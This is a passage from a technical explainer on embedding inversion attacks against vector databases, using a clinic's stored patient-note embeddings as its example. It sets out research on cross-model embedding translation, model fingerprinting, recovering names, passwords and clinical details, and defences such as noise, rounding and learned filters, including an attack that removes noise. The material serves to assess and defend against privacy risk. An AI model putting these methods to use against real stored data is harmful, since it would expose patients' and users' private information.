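Jha and colleagues showed that an attacker who has the clinic's embeddings, but no known pairs and no access to the model, can sometimes translate those embeddings into those of a model they do have. Their method, vec2vec, relies on a conjecture that embedding models arrange texts similarly even when the numbers look unrelated. If notes about chest pain lie close to notes about heart medication in one model, they probably do in another.

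Let x be a stolen embedding and y an embedding from the attacker's own model. The attacker has many of each, but no x and y that they know to come from the same text. A network F translates x into the attacker's space, and a network G translates y the other way. Both pass through a shared intermediate space. Training combines four penalties, known as losses (the formulas show one direction only, and the last is simplified):

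- **Adversarial loss.** Other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool them. This makes the translated embeddings as a group resemble the attacker's own. A similar contest in the shared space makes embeddings from the two models hard to tell apart there.
- **Reconstruction loss.** An embedding that enters the shared space and returns to its original space should come back unchanged. If R is that round trip, the penalty is ‖R(x) − x‖².
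- **Cycle-consistency loss.** An embedding should also survive translation into the other model's space and back, so the penalty is ‖G(F(x)) − x‖².
- **Distance-preserving loss.** Translation should not change how similar two embeddings are to each other. The penalty is (xᵢ·xⱼ − F(xᵢ)·F(xⱼ))².

The adversarial loss isn't enough alone. A translator could move every note about chest pain to where the attacker's model puts parking permits, and the translated embeddings as a whole might still look genuine. Cycle consistency might not prevent this mistake, because G could learn to reverse it. The distance-preserving loss makes it much less likely by penalizing translations that move notes about chest pain away from those about heart medication. In a test on one pair of models, vec2vec matched 91% of texts correctly. Removing any one of the cycle-consistency loss, the distance-preserving loss or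 the adversarial loss in the shared space cut this to about zero.

**Matching.** A match is correct if the translated embedding is closer to the attacker's embedding of the same text than to the attacker's embedding of any other text in the test. There were usually 8,191 other texts. Jha and colleagues trained the translators on Wikipedia-based questions and answers. On more text of that kind, 82% to 100% of matches were correct, depending on the pair of models. On medical records, 1% to 100% were correct.

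The 100% result comes from translating between GTE and Stella, two models built on BERT. Their embeddings of these records match perfectly even without translation, so the result is weak evidence that translation works. For pairs with different base models, the best result on medical records was 60%.

Jha and colleagues tested attribute inference by comparing each translated medical record with 2,673 disease descriptions and checking whether any of the ten closest was correct. For translations between models with different foundations, at least one was correct for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation and 76% to 100% with genuine embeddings from a single model. Translation therefore preserves some medical information but loses most of what an attacker with the right model could get.

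To recover text, Jha and colleagues ran ZSInvert, which queries only the attacker's own model, on the translated embeddings. GPT-4o then answered the same yes-or-no question as in the ZSInvert study. For the best pairs of models, it found that the reconstructions revealed some information from up to 80% of 50 Enron emails and 67% of 50 tweets. One email about an expense report awaiting approval became "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec", from which most readers would learn the topic but little else.

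### How practical is translation?

The attacker needs a fairly large number of stolen embeddings. Given a million of the attacker's own embeddings and 50,000 from the unknown model, vec2vec matched 81% of texts. It matched 92% with a million of each, but only 1% with 10,000 from the unknown model. A small clinic's database might be too small for vec2vec, but a hospital's probably wouldn't be.

Training was also unreliable and slow, usually taking one to seven days on a GPU. When Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators between unrelated models, only three reached 80% matching accuracy within the time allowed. For their main results, they kept the best of several runs. A real attacker would find it harder to pick the best run without knowing the correct matches.

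Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, removed most of this cost with a much simpler method. It sorts each set of embeddings into 20 clusters and measures how similar the clusters' centres are to one another. It then looks for the pairing π of clusters that makes the two patterns of similarity agree best:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}S^{A}_{ij}\,S^{B}_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

Here S^A_ij is the similarity between centres i and j in one model's space, and S^B is the same for the other model. For example, clusters about cardiology, medication and parking might be recognisable from their distances alone. Dar repeats this step 30 times because a single pairing is often wrong. The paired clusters then serve as landmarks. mini-vec2vec pairs each embedding from one model with the average of the 50 embeddings from the other model whose similarities to the landmarks best match its own. It calculates a linear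 map from these approximate pairs, then improves the map by repeatedly finding closer partners and recalculating.

A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and used about 26,000 embeddings from each model. The method matched 96% to 100% of texts across the same 20 model pairings on which vec2vec matched 82% to 100%. Defenders can therefore no longer rely much on vec2vec being slow and unstable.

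Finding suitable text is a harder problem for the attacker. Dar assumes both sets of embeddings come from the same kind of text, and tests only matching, not the recovery of text or attributes. Jha and colleagues applied their translators to medical records and emails, but had trained them on both models' embeddings of Wikipedia-based text. A thief with only the clinic's database would have to train on embeddings of clinical notes, and would need similar notes to embed with their own model. Neither study shows how well translation works when the two collections of text differ.

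### Identifying the embedding model

An attacker who can identify and access the clinic's embedding model does not need translation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) showed how to identify the model behind a search system from its results. The attack does not recover private text, but it can identify the model that an attacker needs for inversion.

The attacker builds a copy of the search system for each candidate model, sends the same question to the real system and every copy, and compares the documents they return. If a copy returns a different set, the attacker rules out its model. The attacker doesn't need similarity scores or the order of the results.

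Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 public embedding models on a collection of about 7,400 web passages. When the system returned three passages per question, 1,249 of 7,433 automatically generated questions could each tell all the models apart. An attacker who picked questions at random usually needed only a few. Strings of random letters also worked. In a test with a complete RAG application, the language model generally refused to answer them, but the system still displayed the passages it had retrieved.

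A system can withhold passages whose similarity to the question is too low. A minimum similarity of 0.6 reduced the number of fully revealing questions from 1,249 to 194. It barely changed search results for some embedding models but ruined them for others. Hiding the retrieved passages would also help, but users could then no longer check where an answer came from.

The attack works only if the real model is among the candidates and the attacker has the documents, which are needed to build the copies. It therefore wouldn't work directly on the clinic's private notes. Raelijohn and colleagues consider systems that search public material, such as a homework helper, where the private information is in the users' questions.

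A simpler way for a thief to start identifying the model is to count the dimensions of the clinic's embeddings. Of the 13 models in the study, only Qwen3-Embedding-4B produces embeddings with 2,560 dimensions, while six produce embeddings with 768. If the thief narrows the list to a few public models, they can download each one and try an inversion attack with it.

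## How much do stored embeddings reveal in practice?

Vec2Text recovered 92% of passages exactly in a favourable test, which used 32-token passages from the same Wikipedia collection as its training data. The clinic's chunks are a few hundred words long, roughly ten times that length, and few of them resemble Wikipedia text.

### Longer texts

Passage length makes the biggest difference to how much text can be recovered. Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of 32-token passages exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 embeddings, but only 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens. Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on the longer passages and got 8.1%.

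Part of this fall is simple arithmetic, because one wrong token spoils an exact match. If each of n tokens had the same independent chance p of being right, then

$$\Pr(\text{exact match})=p^{\,n}$$

An exact recovery rate of 60.9% at 32 tokens implies an error rate of about 1.5% per token, which predicts about 28% exact recovery at 81 tokens. The observed 8% implies an error rate of about 3.1% per token. Longer texts therefore give the attack more chances to make a mistake, and the error rate per token also roughly doubles. This calculation is rough because errors tend to cluster and Morris and colleagues trained a separate network for each length. The attack still recovers most of the words in the longer texts, though token F1 fell from 96 to 84.

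Results on other collections show the same trend. According to the original project's logs, which Seputis and colleagues examined, all these tests used the network trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, with 50 corrections and beam search.

| Text | Average tokens | BLEU, 2023 | BLEU, 2025 reproduction | Token F1, 2023 | Token F1, 2025 reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
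| Tweets about news | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 80.1 |
| Web passages | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Wikipedia passages | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 127 | 22.8 | 8.6 | 59.5 | 42.7 |
| News articles | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 51.5 | 36.4 |

The two teams' results agree closely on the questions and the web passages, but the reproduction's are well below the original's on the rest. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original team used better-trained networks that it never released. The original team also used small samples, with as few as 90 texts for some collections. The rows differ in more than text length, because the network had trained on web passages, which gives that row an advantage over the others.

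The reproduction also produced a result that remains unexplained. The released 128-token network recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages exactly, compared with 60.9% in the original test. The original team had used a different network, trained on 32-token passages, and didn't publish it, so Seputis and colleagues couldn't check the higher figure. They conclude that inversion networks work best on texts of the length they were trained on. Length can't fully explain the result, because the same 128-token network did very well on Quora questions, which are half as long as the passages. One possible reason is that the questions are complete sentences, whereas the passages are the beginnings of longer texts and often break off mid-sentence. Either way, an attacker who doesn't know how the clinic splits its documents may have to train several networks.

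Morris and colleagues didn't test texts longer than 128 tokens, so their results don't cover a typical chunk in the clinic's database. The nearest evidence comes from *ctELM* (2026), in which Ondov, Chang and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to read embeddings of clinical trial abstracts averaging 304 tokens. They embedded each reconstruction and measured its cosine similarity to the embedding of the original. Their model averaged up to 0.87, compared with 0.70 for the published Vec2Text and 0.77 for a version trained further on trial abstracts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two methods decoded embeddings from different models and Vec2Text uses a much smaller language model.

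A similarity of 0.87 indicates that the reconstruction describes the right kind of trial, but it is weak evidence that the details are correct. Ondov and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of random pairs of abstracts and decoded the averages into descriptions of trials that had never taken place. When two medically trained members of the team had to tell a real abstract from an invented one, they chose the invented one as real 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An attacker who decodes a long note could likewise get convincing clinical details that the note never contained.

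*Rep2Text* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a different kind of vector, a language model's internal representation at the last token of its input. Single-word overlap fell from 0.46 for 16-token texts to 0.30 for 256-token texts, while the score for recovering the topic was still 0.68. Like search embeddings, these vectors compress a whole text into one list of numbers. An attacker would therefore probably learn the subject and some of the vocabulary of the clinic's longest chunks.

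### Passwords

Some of the most valuable secrets, such as passwords, are very short. Seputis and colleagues embedded 1,000 passwords from each of three strength classes, all taken from a 2015 leak at the web host 000Webhost, and tried to recover them with the two published Vec2Text networks.

| Password strength | Average tokens | Recovered, OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | Recovered, GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
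| Easy | 3.5 | 36% | 0% |
| Medium | 4.6 | 22% | 0% |
| Hard | 11.2 | 4% | 0% |

Neither network had been trained on passwords. For OpenAI's model, token F1 equaled exact match on easy and medium passwords, which suggests that the attack recovered a password either completely or hardly at all. Seputis and colleagues couldn't explain the zeros for GTR-base, but noted that its network had less training data. Relying on those zeros would be unwise, since a network trained on short strings might do better.

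Each embedding in this test represented only a password. In a real database, a password is more likely to appear in a support ticket or an email, and the test doesn't show how often an attacker could recover it from the embedding of that longer text.

### Commercial models in 2026

OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 dates from 2022. In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes published tests of Vec2Text against two other commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They used five types of text, with 800 samples of each type. Each sample was 60 to 80 characters long, or about a dozen words. The table shows exact-match scores, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, with ROUGE-L in brackets.

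| Text type | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% (62) | 31.6% (75) | 47.4% (86) |
| General instructions | 11.1% (56) | 18.5% (64) | 24.5% (72) |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% (54) | 12.6% (44) | 19.8% (58) |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% (42) | 9.9% (46) | 14.4% (54) |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% (20) | 7.0% (19) | 9.8% (34) |

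The instructions are requests like those people type into a chatbot. Elaasar and Lopes identified the health-related ones by searching for words such as "patient" and "symptom". Many probably begin with stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can complete from very little information. That may be why they were the easiest to recover, and it is a reason not to apply the 47.4% to clinical notes, which the study did not include and which are full of abbreviations, names and measurements.

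The paraphrases support this reading. When a language model paraphrased each general instruction, exact match fell for all three embedding models. The paraphrases may have been less predictable, but the comparison can't rule out other causes.

OpenAI's embeddings revealed the most in every row. With 800 samples, the margin of sampling error on OpenAI's 47.4% is about 3.5 percentage points, so chance in the choice of texts can't explain its 16-point lead over Mistral. But Elaasar and Lopes trained each network only once, and another training run might have produced different scores. Exact-match rates also rose with the number of embedding dimensions (768 for GTR-base, 1,024 for Mistral and 1,536 for OpenAI), but the three models differ in many other ways, so these results can't show whether embedding length explains the ranking.

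These figures probably understate what a patient attacker could recover. The attack recovered only 9.0% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base embeddings here, compared with 92% from the same model in the original test, which used longer texts. Elaasar and Lopes searched far less, with at most five corrections and no beam search, and trained on general web passages instead of Wikipedia.

Exact match also misses a lot of leakage in this study. In one illustrative pair, the original was "What are the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults?" and the reconstruction from OpenAI's embedding was a question about the symptoms and treatment of type 2 diabetes. It counts as a failure, but anyone who knew which patient had asked would learn the condition. Elaasar and Lopes didn't count how many conditions, names or numbers their attack recovered.

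### Names in clinical notes

Morris and colleagues counted names using MIMIC-III, a research collection of hospital records. The public version has no real names, so they used a copy to which other researchers had added fake ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only the notes that still contained a name.

| | First names | Last names | Full names | Whole note exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
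| First guess only | 40% | 28% | 11% | 0% |
| Vec2Text with corrections | 94% | 95% | 89% | 26% |

The network was trained on Wikipedia, so the attacker didn't need medical records to prepare. Most of the improvement came from the corrections, which helps explain why attacks that query the embedding model less, or not at all, tend to miss names.

Vec2Text was also good at recovering general medical words such as "arrived" and "transferred". It was worst at specific descriptions such as "posterior" and "hypoxic", and at multi-word entries such as the time when a patient came off a ventilator. One reconstruction changed the surname Arntson to Arpson but correctly showed that the patient, an infant, was still on a breathing tube. For most patients, the damaging part would be a name and a rough idea of the treatment, but a name alone would be damaging if it came from the database of a fertility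 or addiction clinic.

The attacker can confirm a reconstruction only when its embedding matches the stolen one exactly, which would happen for about a quarter of these notes. Most names in the inexact reconstructions are still correct (about 85%, the figures imply, if each note contains one full name). A blackmailer might act on them despite the errors, which could also harm the people the attack misidentifies.

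This result is limited in the same way as the 92% figure because both come from short texts. A name in a 32-token text makes up a large part of what the embedding has to represent. Nobody has published a comparable count for names that appear only once in a note of several hundred words.

### Pages stored as many vectors

A document's length protects it less when a system stores more than one vector for each passage. Some newer search tools divide an image of each page into about a thousand small squares and store a vector for each square, so the index grows with the page and the tool doesn't have to compress everything into one vector.

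In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) attacked one such tool, Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B, which stores 320 numbers per square. They trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages to redraw a page from its vectors, then tested it on pages from eight professional fields. Text-recognition software could read 47% of the original words in the redrawn pages, and 45% of what the team calls sensitive tokens, meaning numbers, acronyms and capitalized words.

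The attacker in this test had only the stored vectors and publicly available models and documents. The attacker could also infer the shape of the page from the vectors. The tool stores them row by row, and squares directly above one another tend to look alike, so the similarity between vectors peaks at intervals of one row.

Liu and colleagues tested how faithful the redrawn pages were by using each one to search all 19,252 indexed pages. The original ranked first 98.4% of the time. The attack was weaker against a second tool, ColQwen3.5-4.5B, where the original ranked first 70.2% of the time. For that tool, the redrawn pages contained fewer of the right words than the most similar pages from the training set did. The 47% figure therefore doesn't apply to every tool of this type, but a clinic that scans its paper records into such a system shouldn't assume that long pages are safe.

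### What exposed databases have contained

A thief who can read the text doesn't need any of these attacks, and vector databases usually store the text alongside the embeddings, according to Orca Security's *vector database security risks*.

Researchers have found many such databases open to anyone on the internet:

- In 2024, a security researcher found around 30 vector database servers that required no login and contained obviously sensitive material, including private emails, according to Dark Reading's *Hundreds of LLM Servers Expose Corporate, Health & Other Online Data*.
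- In April 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) surveyed 1,170 internet-facing servers running Chroma, a popular open-source vector database. Of these, 406 returned data without a login. Most held only experiments or trivial content, such as descriptions of rental apartments.
- One of the exceptions belonged to My Jedai, a small Russian chatbot company. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) describes survey answers and email addresses from 571 designers who sell their work through the design platform Canva. UpGuard found them by searching the readable text for "gmail.com". My Jedai secured the database a day after UpGuard reported it.
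- Orca Security found patients' diagnoses and photographs, facial recognition records and cloud access keys in open databases, but doesn't say how many databases it examined. One held support tickets in which customers had typed their passwords. Orca's researchers used these to log in to the customers' accounts on other platforms.

Chroma servers are left open mainly because Chroma doesn't require a login unless the operator turns that on. UpGuard notes that anonymous visitors to an open server may be able to change the data as well as read it. Turning on logins may not be enough. ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* describes a flaw in versions 1.0.0 to 1.5.8 that lets an attacker run code before the server checks who they are, and an attacker who controls the server can read any text it holds. More than 73% of the Chroma servers visible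 on the internet were running vulnerable versions.

None of these cases involved inversion, and there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone using it maliciously. Cyborg's *embedding inversion* reports the company's own tests under a heading about real-world attack results, and Cyborg sells encrypted vector storage. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because thieves who copy a database can invert the embeddings on their own machines, where the victim can't detect it. Still, it would not be surprising if inversion were rare, since a criminal who can find readable medical records on an open server has little reason to train an inversion network.

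### When inversion adds to a breach

Inversion matters when someone can get the embeddings but not the text. There are several ordinary ways for this to happen:

- The clinic's host receives only embeddings. Its staff, or a thief who breaks in there, would need inversion to learn much.
- The clinic deletes or encrypts the text but leaves the embeddings readable so that searches still work. Elaasar and Lopes warn that organisations which keep only embeddings in order to hold less personal data may still be holding recoverable text. Removing names from the stored text has the same gap if the software made the embeddings beforehand.
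- Embeddings leak from somewhere other than the main database, such as a cache or the traffic between two services.The questions that staff ask, which reach the host as embeddings too, may be the most exposed of all, because they are short. The Quora questions in the 2023 tests averaged 16 tokens, and Morris and colleagues recovered 66% of them exactly. A nurse who asks whether Maria Keller's chest pain could be a side effect of her medication puts a name, a symptom and a treatment into about the same number of tokens. The two-page note behind the answer would be much harder to reconstruct.

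## Do noise, rounding and learned filters prevent inversion?

An organisation that sends embeddings to an outside host can alter them first. Search only has to rank chunks in roughly the right order, whereas attacks such as Vec2Text depend on fine detail in the embeddings, so a small change might stop the attack without harming search. Researchers have tried random noise, rounding, and neural networks that filter out sensitive content. Unlike encryption or a secret rotation, these defences don't depend on a key.

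A fair test of a defence uses an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs or retrains the attack to defeat it. If an old attack fails on altered embeddings, that shows only that its networks perform poorly on inputs unlike their training data, and a thief has plenty of time to train new ones. Gaussian noise has already failed against adaptive attacks, and 8-bit rounding has not been tested against them. The other defences have been tested against some, but their results are weaker than they first appear.

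### Gaussian noise

Morris and colleagues tried adding a separate random number, drawn from a normal distribution, to each of the embedding's d numbers:

$$\phi_{\text{noisy}}(x)=\phi(x)+\lambda\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,I_d)$$

The setting λ controls the amount of noise, and the noise vector has a typical length of λ√d. For λ = 0.01 and 768 dimensions, that is 0.01 × 27.7, or about 0.28. A random vector in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding. If the embedding has length 1, Pythagoras' theorem therefore gives the cosine similarity between the noisy and original versions:

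$$\cos\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2 d}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.077}}\approx 0.96$$

The noise barely affects search because very little of it points in the direction of any particular question. The similarity between a question and a chunk typically shifts by only about 0.01. The noise is a serious problem for Vec2Text, however, because even the correct text now has a similarity of only 0.96 to the stolen embedding. On clean embeddings, an average guess reaches that similarity after one round of correction. The attacker also can no longer confirm a correct guess by finding an exact match.

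Morris and colleagues tested five noise levels on 32-token texts, with ten rounds of correction. The noise lengths and similarities below assume an embedding of length 1.

| λ | Noise length | Similarity to original | nDCG@10 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.9996 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
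| 1 | 28 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

At λ = 0.01, search quality fell by 2% and BLEU dropped to 13% of its original value. The paper's main text states that λ = 0.1 preserves search and lowers BLEU by 10%, but the full results in its appendix show this effect at 0.001. Using 0.1 would break the search system. Seputis and colleagues found the same overall pattern on five collections and warn that λ needs careful tuning.

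Vec2Text's networks had trained only on clean embeddings, and Morris and colleagues acknowledged that training with noise might help the attack.

### An attack that removes the noise

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents an adaptive attack called DAEI. The attacker never sees a clean embedding but can send texts to an embedding service that adds fresh noise to every result. Submitting the same text ten times is enough to estimate the noise level λ to within about 1%.

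Retraining Vec2Text on noisy embeddings helps only a little. The target embedding and the embedding of each guess now both contain noise, so the difference between them, which guides the corrections, contains noise of length √2 × 0.28, or about 0.4. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise doesn't, so the network ends up basing its corrections on noise.

DAEI therefore cleans the embeddings first. A network h takes a noisy embedding y and estimates the clean one, z. Developers would normally train such a network by comparing its output with z, which this attacker doesn't have. A statistical result that Charles Stein published in 1981 gives the average error without it:

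$$\mathbb{E}\|h(y)-z\|^2=\mathbb{E}\left[\|h(y)-y\|^2+2\lambda^2\sum_i\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial y_i}-d\lambda^2\right]$$

The bracketed terms on the right can be calculated from noisy embeddings. The first measures how far the network moves an embedding, and the second measures how strongly its output reacts to small changes in its input. For a network that copies its input, the first term is 0 and the second is 2dλ², so the estimated error is dλ², or 0.077, which is the squared length of the noise it failed to remove. Training lowers the estimated error by teaching the network to ignore variation that looks like noise.

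Wang and colleagues used up to 7 million texts. They trained Vec2Text's networks on the cleaned embeddings, and cleaned the embedding of every new guess as well. These are the results at λ = 0.01 for texts of up to 32 tokens:

| Attack | GTR-base: BLEU | GTR-base: token F1 | GTE-base: BLEU | GTE-base: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, no noise | 62.5 | 87 | 43.9 | 76 |
| Vec2Text trained on clean embeddings | 13.5 | 50 | 8.5 | 32 |
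| Vec2Text retrained on noisy embeddings | 19.2 | 58 | 12.5 | 40 |
| DAEI | 48.8 | 77 | 31.5 | 63 |

On GTR-base, DAEI reached 78% of the BLEU score that Vec2Text achieved without noise, even though the cleaning network removed only 29% of the squared error. On multiple-choice medical questions, a type of text missing from the training data, DAEI scored 48.7, compared with 66.9 without noise. Wang and colleagues didn't count exact matches or recovered names, so their results don't show how often DAEI would recover a patient's surname correctly.

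Varying the noise level does little to prevent inversion. DAEI trained at λ = 0.01 still scored 39.7 on GTR-base when the noise was twice as strong. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that search stays usable only with slight noise, so the defender can't keep adding more.

Some real attackers would have an easier task. If the clinic uses a public embedding model, an attacker can download it, produce clean embeddings, add noise to them, and train the cleaning network on the matching pairs. The embeddings of the guesses would then contain no noise. An attacker who obtains several separately noised copies of one embedding can also reduce the noise by averaging them. Ten copies would reduce it from 0.28 to about 0.09. A clinic that uses noise should therefore add it once per chunk and keep the result, instead of drawing new noise each time it rebuilds the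 index.

### Rounding to 8 bits

Rounding each number from 32 bits to 8 cuts storage by three quarters, so an organisation may want to do it anyway. In one of the two versions that Seputis and colleagues tested, software scales the embedding so that its largest number becomes 127, then rounds every number to the nearest integer:

$$q_i=\text{round}\left(\frac{127\,e_i}{\max_j e_j}\right)$$

For example, if the largest number is 0.127, then 0.0234 becomes 23, which the software later converts back to 0.023. The other version also shifts the range before rounding and gave almost identical results. The table shows results for the first version on GTR-base embeddings.

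| Collection | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora (questions) | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact (science) | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

Search quality barely changed, while BLEU fell by more than half on four of the five collections. The exception was Quora, whose short questions most resemble what the clinic's staff type into the assistant.

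The size of the drop is puzzling given the noise results. In the example above, rounding changes each number by at most 0.0005, and the vector of all 768 errors has a length of about 0.008. Gaussian noise more than three times as long, at λ = 0.001, lowered BLEU by only a tenth. The effect of rounding may still be real, because Seputis and colleagues mention that Zhuang and colleagues also found it effective, using different methods.

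Seputis and colleagues used the published networks, which had been trained on unrounded embeddings, so their attack was not adaptive. They warn that an attacker could train new networks for rounded embeddings. Rounding is probably easier to defeat than noise because it isn't random. An attacker who can run the embedding model can round the embedding of each guess in the same way, and the correct text will still match the stolen embedding exactly. A rounded embedding also has more than enough room for the text, since 768 numbers of 8 bits make 6,144 bits and a 32-token passage needs at most about 480. Rounding is a reasonable way to save space, but a clinic shouldn't count on it for privacy.

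### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from a randomised output, whatever attack they use. Suppose a procedure M turns a text into a noisy embedding. In the strict version for data that leaves its owner, every pair of texts x and x′ and every set O of possible outputs must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(x)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in O]$$

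A smaller ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.1, no output is more than about 1.1 times as likely for one text as for another, so a thief learns almost nothing about which text produced it. At ε = 10, an output can be up to about 22,000 times as likely for one text as for another.

The strict version is useless for search, because a note about chest pain and a notice about parking permits would need almost indistinguishable embeddings. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, use a common alternative that protects similar texts more strongly than different ones:

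$$\Pr[M(x)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}\,\Pr[M(x')\in O]$$

Suppose two versions of Maria Keller's note differ only in the surname, and their embeddings are 0.1 apart. At ε = 10, one version is at most e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other to produce any given noised embedding. A thief might learn that the note concerns chest pain but would have little evidence for one surname over the other.

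The standard way to achieve this is to add Laplace noise, whose probability density is proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖) for a noise vector z. The average length of the noise is d/ε, where d is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions and ε = 10, the noise would average 77 times the length of a unit-length embedding, and search would fail completely. Reducing the average to 0.28, a level at which search still works, requires raising ε to about 2,800. The permitted ratio for the two surnames is then about e²⁸⁰, which is too large for the guarantee to provide any meaningful protection. Laplace noise at usable levels may still hinder an attack, but as with Gaussian noise, this has to be tested by experiment.

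Kim and colleagues ran such an experiment with Zero2Text, the attack that learns to imitate the embedding model while generating text. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on biomedical texts, with ALGEN for comparison. The noise lengths and similarities follow from the formula for embeddings of length 1.

| ε/d | Noise length | Similarity to original | ALGEN | Zero2Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 1 | 14.2 | 25.6 |
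| 4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 13.7 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 12.5 | 24.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 11.2 | 22.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 | 10.6 | 19.3 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.24 | 9.6 | 13.8 |

Adding noise of the same magnitude as the embedding lowered Zero2Text's score by only about a tenth. A second mechanism, which randomises the embedding's direction, gave nearly the same results. This is probably because Zero2Text ranks candidate texts by their similarity to the target, much as a database ranks chunks by their similarity to a question. Noise that preserves the database's ranking will therefore tend to preserve Zero2Text's ranking too.

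Kim and colleagues didn't redesign Zero2Text for noisy embeddings, so an adaptive attacker might do better still. The strongest noise cut Zero2Text's score by almost half, but they didn't measure whether search would still work at that noise level.

### SPARSE: more noise where it matters

Tsai and colleagues argue that equal noise in every dimension is wasteful if a few dimensions carry most of the sensitive information. With their method, SPARSE, the data's owner first chooses what to protect, such as names or diseases. Software then makes a copy of each training sentence without those words. A small network learns to tell the embeddings of the originals from those of the copies, using as few dimensions as possible. This produces a weight m_i for each dimension, scaled to average 1, and the noise follows the density

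$$f(z)\propto\exp\left(-\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{m_i}}\right)$$

The noise in each dimension is proportional to √m_i, so a dimension with a weight of 1.8 gets three times as much as one with a weight of 0.2. The privacy guarantee also becomes uneven. Tsai and colleagues call it comparable to that of ordinary Laplace noise, but their bound allows the exponent to be up to 1,000 times larger if the smallest weight is close to zero.

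They measured leakage as the share of sensitive words, here named entities, that reappeared in Vec2Text's reconstructions. These are the results for FiQA, the finance collection:

| ε | Leakage, Laplace | Leakage, SPARSE | nDCG@10, Laplace | nDCG@10, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77% | 77% | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| 20 | 56% | 53% | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| 10 | 35% | 32% | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 13% | 8% | 0.106 | 0.149 |

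The ε values are useful only for comparing rows. According to the formula, search should have failed at ε = 10, but it still worked, so either the embeddings had norms far above 1 or the experiments used a different scale.

SPARSE beat ordinary Laplace noise on both measures at every setting, but only slightly where search still worked well. At ε = 20, search lost less than 3% of its quality, but more than half of the entities still leaked. The advantage was sometimes larger on clinical notes averaging 15 words. At ε = 10, SPARSE reduced leakage of the patient's sex from 88% to 28%, while Laplace noise reduced it to 43%. For diseases, SPARSE reduced leakage from 70% to 18%, and Laplace noise reduced it to 23%. Tsai and colleagues didn't report search quality for these notes.

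Deleting sensitive words before embedding the text may be a better option. On FiQA, this lowered nDCG@10 to 0.212, slightly worse than SPARSE at ε = 10. But SPARSE still leaked about a third of the entities at that setting, whereas an embedding can't directly reveal a word that was never in the text. Tsai and colleagues prefer SPARSE because it removes more leakage per point of lost search quality at ε = 20, but most entities still leak at that setting. However, deletion protects only the words that the software finds.

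Tsai and colleagues partly adapted their attacks to SPARSE by retraining each one on embeddings with the defence applied, which is more than Morris or Seputis and their colleagues did. But Tsai and colleagues didn't try to remove the noise before inverting the embeddings, a step that made far more difference than retraining in the DAEI tests. Their default attack, Vec2Text, also wasn't always the strongest. On a collection of sentence pairs at ε = 10, it recovered 19% of the entities protected by SPARSE, while the much simpler method of predicting individual words recovered 30%. Without noise, Vec2Text recovered 60% and the simpler method 53%.

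### EGuard: a learned filter

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*, replace noise with a neural network. Their filter, EGuard, converts each embedding e into another embedding e′ of the same size. Training has two aims: e′ should reveal as little as possible about the text x, and it should still work for a chosen set of tasks. Mutual information measures the first aim:

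$$I(x;e')=H(x)-H(x\mid e')$$

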